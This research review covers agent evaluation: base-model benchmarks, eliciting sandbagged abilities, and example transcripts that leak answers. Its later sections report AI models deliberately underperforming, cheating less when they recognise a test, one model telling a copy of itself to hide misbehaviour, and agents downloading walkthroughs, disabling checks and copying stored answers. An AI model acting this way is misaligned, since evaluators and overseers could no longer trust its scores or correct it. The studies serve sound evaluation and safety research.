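Qin and colleagues ran all six base models eight times per task on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 covers command-line work, and BrowseComp-Plus covers research that requires searching through documents. SWE-agent and OpenHands are public scaffolds for programming agents. The table gives the average success rate on a single attempt.

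| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 33.0% | 19.8% | 20.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 4.0% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 14.6% |

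The same two models lead everywhere and the same two come last, but the scaffold still changes individual scores. Qwen3.5-9B gained 11 points from OpenHands, while Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 3. Cheating by looking up answers online can't explain the results on SWE-bench Verified, because only 17 of 24,000 transcripts made with SWE-agent contained an apparent attempt to find the reference solution online.

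### Base models compared with post-trained ones

For two of the models, Qin and colleagues also tested the post-trained version on SWE-bench Verified.

| Share of attempts | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Agent ran tests | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Agent revised the code after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
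| Agent explicitly submitted | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
| Agent left no change to the code | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

Both base models usually tested their work but often failed to act on the result or to finish. This suggests that post-training made the agents more persistent and reliable at a routine the base models could already partly follow.

The size of the improvement is much less certain. The base models had opening steps, a special format and hints, while the post-trained models ran in the original SWE-agent scaffold, so the researchers call the comparison descriptive. The set-up may have lowered the post-trained Qwen's score, since the model explicitly submitted in only about half of its attempts. Yu and colleagues report 69.2% for the same model on the same benchmark. Depending on which published scores one compares, post-training added 15 points (49.4 against 34.2),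 35 points (69.2 against 34.2) or 49 points (69.2 against the 20.2 without an opening).

The number of attempts also matters. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions and found that the base models catch up when both get enough attempts. In ASAP, the Qwen base model solved 56.2% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, more than its post-trained version solved in one. MiMo's base model reached 59.4%, well short of its post-trained version's 74.0%.

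### Turning transcripts into static questions

A year before ASAP, much the same group considered it infeasible to run base models on complete agent tasks. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) instead turned successful transcripts into 3,727 questions about software and 2,255 about research. In a typical question, the model gets the first steps of a transcript and has to choose the best plan for the next step or write the next command. Most prompts begin with three solved examples so that the model answers in the right form.

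Ordinary tests had poorly predicted how models would perform after post-training. Six models with nearly equal scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, later differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. APTBench scores matched the later results much better. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten models, the rank correlation between APTBench scores and later results was 0.88 for the software questions and 0.90 for the research questions, where 1 would mean an identical order.

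They also audited 1,682 of the software questions, largely by automated review, and judged 43% of them invalid because the official answer was wrong or another option was just as good. In one question, two options had identical wording but only one counted as correct. APTBench can evidently still rank models, but a score of 50% doesn't mean a model makes the right decision half the time.

Yu and colleagues built their own questions around the decisive step. One of their measures is how well the model predicts the successful action, in bits per byte:

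Bits per byte = −(1/b) Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | everything before tᵢ)

Here the tᵢ are the tokens of the action and b is its length in bytes. A lower value means that the model gave the action a higher probability for its length. In the second measure, the model picks the successful action from four options, the other three of which failed the task's tests. The third measure is the test in which the base model takes over and finishes the task. With transcripts from a separate benchmark, the three measures had rank correlations of 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95 with post-trained scores on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation for the short programming problems that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 was −0.39. With only ten models, small differences between these correlations mean little.

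The multiple-choice approach relies on models being able to recognise good work before they can produce it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found support for this outside agent tasks. They had base models choose between a good answer and a subtly flawed one on medical, legal and financial questions, complex instructions and creative writing. The results correlated above 0.9 with the quality of the post-trained models' own answers. Transcripts may not be necessary, since *PACE* (2026) predicts agent scores from 100 ordinary test questions with an average error of 3.8 percentage points.

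### What a developer can learn before post-training

A developer might use base-model tests to choose training data, or to decide which version of a model to put through expensive post-training. Qin and colleagues tried ASAP on nine versions of their own model saved during pre-training. In the last third of one late stage, the ASAP score rose by 4.4 points while the average of conventional tests rose by 0.1. In another stage, which used more question-and-answer data, the conventional average rose more than the ASAP score.

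The transcripts also showed which skills had changed. During that question-and-answer stage, valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, but the success rate remained low. It jumped from 10% to 27% in the next stage, when the model began to edit and test code much more often. The developers had just added agent transcripts to the training data, but they had also increased the context length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the training transcripts may not explain the whole increase.

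This kind of diagnosis is the main advantage over static questions. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5, for example, needed different remedies. When Qwen changed the code, 44% of its patches were correct, compared with 63% for MiMo, but MiMo more often explored until the attempt ended without changing anything. Multiple-choice questions would not show this difference, but they would take far less compute, since eight runs of SWE-bench Verified require 4,000 attempts for every version of a model.

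Predicting results after post-training is harder. Qin and colleagues gave four of the base models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples, and their ranking did not change. A random ordering of four models would match the original ranking one time in 24, so this is modest evidence.

Another NVIDIA team had less success predicting post-training results. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tracked several base-model measures, including bits per byte at the decisive step. All improved with further training, but they did not follow the post-training results closely enough to guide decisions. The team relied instead on the same short fine-tuning run for each candidate, which still used 33 billion tokens.

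The two NVIDIA studies compared different sets of models, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Yu and colleagues' ten models came from different families and ranged from 39% to 81% after post-training. Singhal and colleagues had to choose between versions of one model that differed by a few points. They also showed how easily training can raise a particular measure. A model trained on a mixture with many records of code changes could reconstruct 30% of files from their edit histories, compared with 1% after training without those records.

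Some base models are now trained on agent transcripts. Singhal and colleagues made such transcripts 10% of the data in the stage before post-training, and in *No Second Run* (2026) transcripts made up 15% of the final stage of pre-training. A base model trained this way has already learned the format of a transcript, so a good ASAP score partly reflects earlier training on agent work.

A low score may understate what a model can do. In Qin and colleagues' test, the light fine-tuning added about 12 points to the scores of the two weakest models but only about 3 to those of the two stronger ones. The weak models may have learned new skills from the 70,000 examples, or ASAP may have failed to bring out skills they already had. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore still has to train the model to act as an agent before testing it, as METR recommended in 2024.

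## Can example transcripts bring out abilities a model is holding back?

A model that knows how to act as an agent may still score below its ability because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the main experiments on this problem, correct examples in the prompt did not reliably restore the missing performance, but fine-tuning on a single correct example often did. The sandbagging was artificial, because the researchers had trained the models to underperform.

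### Three explanations for the same failure

An agent that fails to break into a practice server may lack the necessary knowledge of encryption. It may have that knowledge but not understand how to use the tools or submit the answer. Or it may be able to do the whole task but make mistakes deliberately, perhaps because its training or instructions favour looking harmless. The transcripts could look much the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

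| Reason for the failure | A good example in the prompt | Fine-tuning on a few good examples |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Helps only if it teaches the missing skill or contains the answer | Usually helps little, because a few examples rarely teach a hard skill |
| Nobody has shown the model how to use the ability | Often helps | Often helps |
| The model is sandbagging | May not help | Often helped in tests with artificial sandbagging |

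Because fine-tuning can help in both of the last two cases, a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of tasks. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit it, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the ability. A request to translate like a professional is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

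### Password-locked models

When a real model fails, evaluators don't know what it could have scored, so they can't tell whether an elicitation method has brought out everything. A password-locked model provides a known answer. Researchers fine-tune a strong model on two sets of examples:

- tasks without a password, each paired with a weak model's answer
- tasks with a password before and after the text, each paired with a strong answer

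The resulting model performs well with the password and poorly without it. Another team, or the same one, then tries to restore the good performance without using the password. If the model scores S₀ without the password, Sₚ with it and Sₑ after elicitation, then

share of hidden performance recovered = (Sₑ − S₀) / (Sₚ − S₀)

If a model scores 20% while holding back, 60% at full ability and 50% with the elicitation method, the method has recovered 75% of the hidden performance. An evaluator can test a single technique this way or, as METR suggests, a whole procedure.

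Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four kinds of task: programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. On the three that require a long answer, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full written answer is harder to memorise and gives the model more information than a choice between four letters, which carries at most two bits.

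Training on one category of mathematics problem also restored performance on the others. For a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations from one subject helped with the other, sometimes even when the two had different passwords. But demonstrations from a subject the researchers had not locked were much less effective.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When the weaker model Llama 7B wrote them, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often scored well below what they achieved with the password, however many demonstrations they received. This could become a bigger problem as models become more capable than the experts who write the demonstrations. On the code explanations, even good demonstrations did not bring the model up to its score with the password, probably because it could not imitate them well.

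If nobody can demonstrate a task but a program can check the answers, evaluators can use reinforcement learning instead. In one method, the locked model produced 640 answers per round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the performance on programming and code explanations. It worked much less well on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it produced too few correct answers to learn from.

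*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also used password-locked models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites it and the 2024 experiments as evidence that fine-tuning on a few samples is effective, then tests this and other methods under harder conditions.

### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, divided researchers into two teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

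Two of the five models were sandbagging, and both were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test by imitating a much smaller Llama model. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks. The other three were harmless, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple occasionally switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic. Yew was a small model padded with 300 layers that did nothing, so it seemed very weak for its size.

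In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, examined the models' internal activity, and tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including psalms and orders to underperform. It classified only one model correctly and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Some harmless models gained more from the prompts than Cedar did. In a later analysis, the average gain did not differ significantly between tests on which a model was sandbagging and tests on which it was not.

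One example transcript did sharply raise a model's score, but that model, Maple, was not sandbagging. Maple succeeded in 5% of its tic-tac-toe games at first, and in 48% after the blue team put a successful game in the prompt. The blue team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, but the red team had made Maple from a model that succeeded only 4% of the time. The transcript showed Maple how to call the game's tools correctly, and because the opponent always played the same way, Maple could also copy the moves.

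In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test it tried, the team trained a model repeatedly on a single transcript of a Claude model solving a task from that test, then kept the highest-scoring version. After this training, Cedar did better than it had with its password, and the team recognised it as a sandbagger. The team had no time to train Yew, or to train Oak on a hacking transcript. When the researchers trained Oak on one after the game, its hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points.

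| Method | Cedar | Oak, on hacking tasks | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples and other prompts | Little reliable gain | A gain of 8 points | Many similar gains |
| Fine-tuning on one correct example from the same test | Full recovery | Full recovery, in the later analysis | Some gains of around 10 points, and larger ones in tic-tac-toe |
| Fine-tuning on one correct example from another test | Mostly large gains | Almost none | Some gains |
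| Training the model not to refuse requests | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

Even after the second phase, the blue team had classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because fine-tuning had also improved harmless ones. Removing sandbagging is therefore easier than proving that it was there. A fine-tuned score is also a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding. Oak gained more from fine-tuning than the 13 points its password added, so the training must have improved something else as well, though picking the best version may have inflated the result.

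Oak resisted training on other tests, which is consistent with what Greenblatt and colleagues found for subjects they had not locked. A transcript of an ordinary programming task may therefore fail to bring out the hacking ability of a model that sandbags only on hacking. Evaluators normally take examples from outside the test set to avoid giving away answers, so they may need a transcript of a different task that involves the same kind of dangerous work.

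Training against refusals had worked in some earlier research, including *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training data much closer to the test.

Oak often failed by writing "function" where the tool format required "name", so the scaffold couldn't read its commands. The red team thought a more tolerant scaffold might remove the difference between Oak's scores with and without the password. An evaluator following METR's guidelines could classify the error as a spurious failure and correct it without suspecting sandbagging.

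### Why training may work when a prompt fails

We can think of a password-locked model as a mixture of two behaviours. For a prompt x and an answer y,

P(y | x) = q(x) · P_strong(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) · P_weak(y | x)

Here q(x) is close to 1 if the prompt contains the password and close to 0 otherwise. An example transcript becomes part of x, so it helps only if it raises q. The Bayesian account of in-context learning suggests it should, because a good answer in the prompt is more likely to come from the strong behaviour.

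But the people who create a lock can train the model not to treat a correct example as evidence that it should answer correctly. For the multiple-choice questions, Greenblatt and colleagues put a correctly answered example in the prompt and still trained the model to imitate the weak answers, unless the prompt also contained the password.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can change q itself. Each training step makes the model more likely to answer correctly when the prompt lacks the password. The model already has the strong behaviour, so the easiest way to fit the demonstration may be to use that behaviour even without the password. This would explain why a single demonstration can be enough, and why the improvement carries over to other questions.

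A model that sandbags for strategic reasons could ignore an example. If it already knows how to solve the task, a demonstration gives it no new information that would change its decision to fail. Fine-tuning acts on its behaviour directly, whether or not it has a reason to cooperate.

However, the evidence against examples in prompts is weaker than the evidence for fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are a poor test of prompting methods because they made no special effort to train the models to resist them. In the auditing game, prompting failed on Cedar, which the red team had trained to be hard to distinguish from a weaker model. Prompting might have worked on a sandbagging model that was less carefully prepared.

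Fine-tuning also has practical limits. An outside evaluator may not be allowed to train the model. Demonstrations from another model can disrupt a reasoning model's own reasoning, and for open-ended research there may be no good demonstrations to train on. Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning where evaluators can at least judge the results. In the short term, they recommend that developers fine-tune on examples from the test itself, even if they can't tell whether a model is sandbagging.

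### How realistic are artificial locks?

Artificial sandbagging is probably easier to undo than the natural kind. A password-locked model follows a simple rule, whereas sandbagging that a model develops on its own might depend on many features of its situation. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to do well on the same tasks when given the password, which may have made the strong behaviour unusually easy to elicit.

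Locks that researchers add by fine-tuning a finished model may be easier to remove than locks trained in from the start. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later, but fine-tuning still unlocked them with few demonstrations.

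A natural sandbagger might also resist training. It could perform well whenever it suspected it was in training and keep failing elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it could use a strategy called exploration hacking, in which it fails so consistently that there is no success to reward. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the 32,000 answers in Greenblatt and colleagues' 50 rounds would have only about a 27% chance of including a success.

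In other respects, artificial sandbagging may be harder to detect than natural sandbagging. The red team had trained Cedar when and how to fail, so it did not have to work this out, and its transcripts contained no plan for the blue team to find. A natural sandbagger may have to reason about which questions to get wrong and how to make the mistakes look plausible, and that reasoning could reveal the sandbagging.

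The way a sandbagger is created affects how genuine its mistakes look. In an earlier practice game, the red team trained one model, Tarun, on answers from a model instructed to make subtle mistakes. Tarun sometimes subtracted 1 from a variable or multiplied it by 10 for no reason, and the blue team caught it by reading its transcripts. Cedar's mistakes looked genuine because Cedar imitated a model that really was weaker.

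Tests with noise support the same conclusion. Adding random noise to a model's weights can disrupt whatever makes it underperform. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, this roughly doubled the scores of models that were sandbagging because they had been told to, but it raised scores by an average of only 9% on the tasks where Cedar and Oak underperformed.

### Detecting sandbagging from answers and activations

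Some sandbagging shows up as a score lower than guessing would produce. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses will get about 25 right, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer right is about 1 in 7,000. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this principle to detect people who fake memory problems, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied it to small language models that were told to underperform.

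The models favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks option B will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly distributed, so a test for below-chance scores won't catch it. The follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), found this pattern in Llama-3-8B and proposes checking the distribution of answers, but notes that a more sophisticated model could imitate the usual distribution. Training had already taken Cedar in this direction by teaching it to reproduce the smaller model's probabilities for each word.

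A probe is a simple program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, so it does not depend on visible mistakes. Probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but Baobab's double negatives also set them off, and they failed on Oak. The blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the correct signal. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), later research also found that probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

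*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a test that lets the model reason about sandbagging. The model answers data-analysis questions in a plain condition and in one with an added note. The note says that the model has answered ten questions correctly so far and that models with more than ten correct answers will have their ability to sabotage research removed. The instructions also give the model a goal it could not pursue after such a change and tell it to underperform covertly.

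An answer counts as sandbagging only if it is wrong and a second model, after reading the whole transcript, concludes that the mistake was deliberate. Evaluators can estimate the model's ability from the plain condition, but that estimate would be too low if the model were sandbagging there too.

### METR's reading of GPT-5's reasoning

An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning in 2025 helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, or sandbagging. The same review detected many cases of cheating, so GPT-5 was evidently not hiding everything it did wrong. This makes the lack of clear evidence of sandbagging more informative.

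METR also put false labels in some tasks, according to a passage from its GPT-5 report that Ivanov quotes in a forum post. GPT-5 was more likely to refuse when a label described the task as a test of dangerous cyber abilities or gave refusal as the desired behaviour. It rarely mentioned this influence in its final output, so someone who read only that output would usually not have known why it refused.

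Outsiders can't fully check METR's reading because METR removed some material from the public version of the report. Replying to a question about the report, Sato said this material included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of the assurance checklist. He said the omissions didn't affect the conclusions.

This method works only if a model's reasoning reflects what it is doing. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) therefore valued OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning. OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that it might be more worried if a future model showed far fewer such problems, because that model could have learned to avoid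 detection.

### Models that recognise what a test is for

To sandbag only on dangerous tasks, a model has to recognise them. OpenAI found that as training improved the abilities of o3 and newer models, they reasoned more about how a task was graded or supervised. This happened in capability tests as well as in alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave.

On 16 November 2026, METR published a note by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor on how well models distinguish alignment tests from capability tests. They had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. UK AISI made its scaffold more realistic until models could no longer reliably distinguish it from real use, but when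 asked, they could still recognise alignment tests from the tasks themselves.

If a model can tell an alignment test from a capability test, good behaviour in the first is weak evidence that it will try its best in the second. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a related result on cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempted it to, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. peralice describes the experiment, which took a couple of days, as very tentative.

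A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially. A false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

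An example transcript could have the same effect, since it shows the model what kind of work the evaluator wants. A transcript of an expert breaking into a server might teach an honest model to use the tools, but it might also help a sandbagging model recognise a test of dangerous abilities. An evaluator could check for this by running the same hacking tasks with each of two transcripts that demonstrate the same tools, one from an attack and one from routine maintenance. If the model scored lower with the attack transcript, the evaluator would have a reason to look for sandbagging, though the model might simply have learned less from that transcript.

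## When does an example transcript give away the answer?

An example transcript can raise an agent's score by showing it how to work or by supplying the solution, and evaluators can't tell which happened from the score alone. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* when they used TAU-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks such as changing an airline booking. The benchmark's official code included an agent with worked examples in its prompt. After the researchers had spent about $1,000 running this agent with several models, an AI-assisted review of the logs showed that the examples contained tasks from the test itself. They withdrew all of that agent's results.

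### From format to solution

The closer an example is to the test task, the more of the answer it can give away. Suppose the agent has to repair a program that misreads dates.

| Closeness to the test task | Example transcript | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | An agent lists the files and submits | How to issue commands and finish |
| Different task, same tools | An agent sets up a small web server | Working habits, such as testing before submission |
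| Same family | An agent repairs report.py, which misread amounts | A method for finding and correcting misread data |
| Same task | An agent repairs the program in the test | The answer |

An example transcript can raise an agent's score considerably just by showing the expected format. According to *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), a general-purpose agent ranked low on TAU-bench largely because many of its conversations never formally ended, and the benchmark calculates a score only when they do. An example that showed how to end a conversation could have fixed this without teaching the agent anything about the airline tasks.

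Solution leakage starts when an example reveals something about the test task that the instructions leave out and that would be useless on most other tasks. It might be a password, the name of the faulty file, or the one method out of five that works. METR draws a similar line between general and task-specific knowledge. Even a transcript that stops partway through the task can leak the solution. ASAP's openings stop at three steps because some longer ones showed parts of the patch.

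### What a gain says about different users

Whether an example is fair depends on which user the test is supposed to represent. If the test measures what a beginner could do with a public model, the evaluator can include examples that a beginner could write or download. The evaluator can then count the full gain from an example that shows the format or an unrelated task.

A criminal group with experienced hackers would probably have records of earlier break-ins, so a test without same-family transcripts would underestimate what the group could get from the model. But a test with those transcripts would measure the model together with the group's knowledge, and it would be misleading to present the result as what the model can do for anybody.

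It is sometimes realistic to give an agent a transcript of the same task. For example, a criminal might break into one company and have an agent repeat the recorded attack on others that run the same software. The evaluator can test this on a copy of the original system with new addresses, file names and passwords, so that the agent has to adapt the recorded commands. Success would show that the agent can repeat a known attack, but not that it could have discovered one.

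Leakage is much less of a problem when interpreting failures. If an agent fails with the solution in its prompt, it apparently can't carry out the steps even when it sees them. That is stronger evidence of inability than a failure without help, provided the agent is trying and the example leaves enough room for its own work. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability may therefore have good reason to include a condition that leaks the answer, as long as successes in that condition don't count toward the main score.

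### A controlled test

An evaluator can measure what each kind of example contributes by running the same model and scaffold on the same tasks under four conditions. The token budget and the introduction to the example stay the same, and the transcripts should be similar in length. Here are invented results for 100 tasks, with one attempt per task in each condition.

| Example in the prompt | Success rate | Gain over the previous row | Standard error of the gain |
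|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | | |
| Unrelated task, same tools | 31% | 7 points | 6.3 points |
| Same family | 40% | 9 points | 6.7 points |
| Same task | 70% | 30 points | 6.7 points |

The last column treats all runs as independent. For success rates p₁ and p₂ on n tasks, the standard error is then

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With rates of 0.24 and 0.31 and a sample size of 100 for each, the standard error of the difference is 0.063. The 95% confidence interval for the 7-point gain from the unrelated example runs from about −5 to 19 points, so that example may have had no effect. The 16-point difference between no example and a same-family example is clearer, with an interval from about 3 to 29 points.

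Comparing the results task by task removes the noise from differences in task difficulty. Only the tasks whose result changes provide evidence about the example's effect.

Suppose the agent solved 19 tasks in both conditions, 12 only with the unrelated example and 5 only without it, and failed the other 64 both times. If b is the number of tasks it solved only with the example and c the number it solved only without it, then

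Paired SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

This gives a standard error of 4.1 points, and the interval narrows to about −1 to 15. The evidence is better but still inconclusive. If the example made no difference, each of the 17 changed tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14% of the time. Running each task several times would reduce the remaining noise.

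Neither formula accounts for chance in the choice of transcript. If the evaluator uses one unrelated transcript for all 100 tasks, the result applies to that transcript, and another might do better or worse. It would be safer to prepare several transcripts for each condition and assign them to tasks at random.

### Replacing the right answer with a wrong one

The 30-point gain from same-task transcripts could come from the agent copying the answer or from a demonstration that fitted the task unusually well. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) separates the effect of a correct answer from that of extra material by adding a wrong answer in the same form.

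Three small open models answered questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. In one condition, the models could search only the intended sources. In another, one source also stated the correct answer, and in the third, the same source stated a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. Llama-3.1-8B answered 53% of the questions correctly without the added statement, 71% with the right answer and 45% with the wrong one. Across the three models, scores were 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one. Part of that difference arose because scores were 7 or 8 points lower with the wrong answer than with no added statement.

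The leak also distorted the comparison between models, because a model that answers fewer questions correctly on its own has more to gain from a leak. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5 points higher than the smaller Qwen2.5-14B without the added answer, but the lead disappeared when both models could find it.

An evaluator could adapt this method by changing the decisive detail in a same-task transcript, such as which file the expert repairs, and editing the later steps to match. If the agent succeeded 38% of the time with the altered transcripts in the invented test, 32 of the 70 points would depend on the right detail. The result is harder to interpret for agents than for question answering, because an agent can try the wrong repair, see it fail and find the right one.

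Leaks can also be spread over several examples. Luo and Peng tested pairs of sources in which one connected the question to a meaningless code and the other connected the code to an answer. Models still scored 12 to 15 points higher when that answer was right than when it was wrong. A simple detector that looked for one source covering both the question and the answer had worked well on direct leaks, but it tended to rank runs with these split leaks below honest ones. The experiment used only 36 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, an evaluator should check the whole set of examples together, since one transcript may show which file stores a password and another how to open that file.

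### Pricing expert help in bits

Sometimes an expert helps during the run itself, and calling the result either a success or a failure would lose information. In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced a method that measures such help in bits. When the agent is about to go wrong, the model proposes several actions and the expert picks one. A choice among N equally likely options provides at most log₂ N bits of information, so the total price of a run is

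Expert help in bits = Σ log₂ Nᵢ, summed over all the expert's choices

Suppose an expert chooses once from eight proposals and twice from four. This provides 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 bits of help. If exactly one proposal is right each time and the agent would otherwise pick at random, its chance of making all three choices correctly is 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%. In 100 independent attempts, it would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming it handles the rest of the task reliably. If a run needed 30 bits of help, the chance per attempt would be about one in a billion, too low for repeated attempts to be practical.

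The number of bits gives only a rough estimate of the agent's unaided success rate. If three of the eight proposals would have worked, the first choice should count as log₂(8/3), or 1.4 bits, and the method makes the agent look weaker than it is. The agent may also have been lucky at the steps where the expert didn't intervene, which would make it look stronger than it is.

The method can also put a price on some hints. Telling an agent which of 16 files contains the fault is worth 4 bits if the agent had no idea where to look. A whole transcript is harder to price because most of its text has nothing to do with the test task. We could instead compare success rates:

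Effective help in bits = log₂(success rate with the example / success rate without it)

An increase from 24% to 70% is worth 1.5 bits by this measure, but that average can cover very different cases. An example that raises the success rate on one task from 50% to 100% is worth 1 bit, while one that raises it from 0.1% to 100% is worth 10 bits and has almost certainly supplied the solution. Measuring a rate of 0.1% takes thousands of runs, so this calculation is practical only for tasks that are cheap to run.

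### Agents that find the answer themselves

An agent with internet access may find an example of the same task on its own. Hamin and Edelman describe several such cases for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. They define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. One form is solution contamination, in which the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the solution. Another is grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

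CAISI searched its old transcripts with an AI tool, and people checked the successful cases. The percentages are minimum estimates.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code, which contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
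| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

In one Cybench run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of the secret string and submitted the match. The walkthrough served the same purpose as an expert transcript of the test task. An evaluator who counted this run under the no-example condition of the controlled test would have misclassified it.

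Blocking the internet doesn't stop every leak. CAISI found that agents had read a Cybench solution in a configuration file they could access. It also found many more attempts to cheat than successes. In one analysis, every model tried to guess a secret string on at least one Cybench task, but none of the guesses worked.

The true rates may be higher. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues searched groups of related transcripts together and found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%). We can't compare this directly with CAISI's 0.3%, which is a share of logs from a different collection of runs.

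Stein and colleagues also examined ForgeCode, the top agent on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, with a score of 81.8%. The agent used a file of notes. For one task, the file included the expected answer, along with a note that an earlier run had failed because it gave the wrong one. The agent copied the expected answer and then checked it against the same file. When the researchers replaced every run that mentioned the notes with the corresponding run from the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell to 71.7%, which would have put ForgeCode in 14th place. The notes clearly contained exact answers for only two tasks, so some of the replaced successes may have been legitimate.

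Stein and colleagues blame the developer for putting the answers in the scaffold. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* instead reports that the agent itself repeatedly downloaded solutions and added them to its notes. The organisers set the scores of those runs to zero. Their rules now count it as cheating for a developer to give an agent task-specific information. A same-task transcript would plainly break this rule, but it is less clear whether a same-family transcript would.

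CAISI judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent broke an explicit rule. The same approach is useful for example transcripts. An agent that uses an answer from its prompt has done nothing wrong, but its success is no better evidence of skill than if it had stolen the answer.

### Published transcripts and training data

Publishing transcripts helps other people find mistakes. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* cites the example of SWE-bench, whose public logs let outsiders check how much agents had benefited from looking up future versions of the code. Kapoor and colleagues also released the logs of all 21,730 runs in their study.

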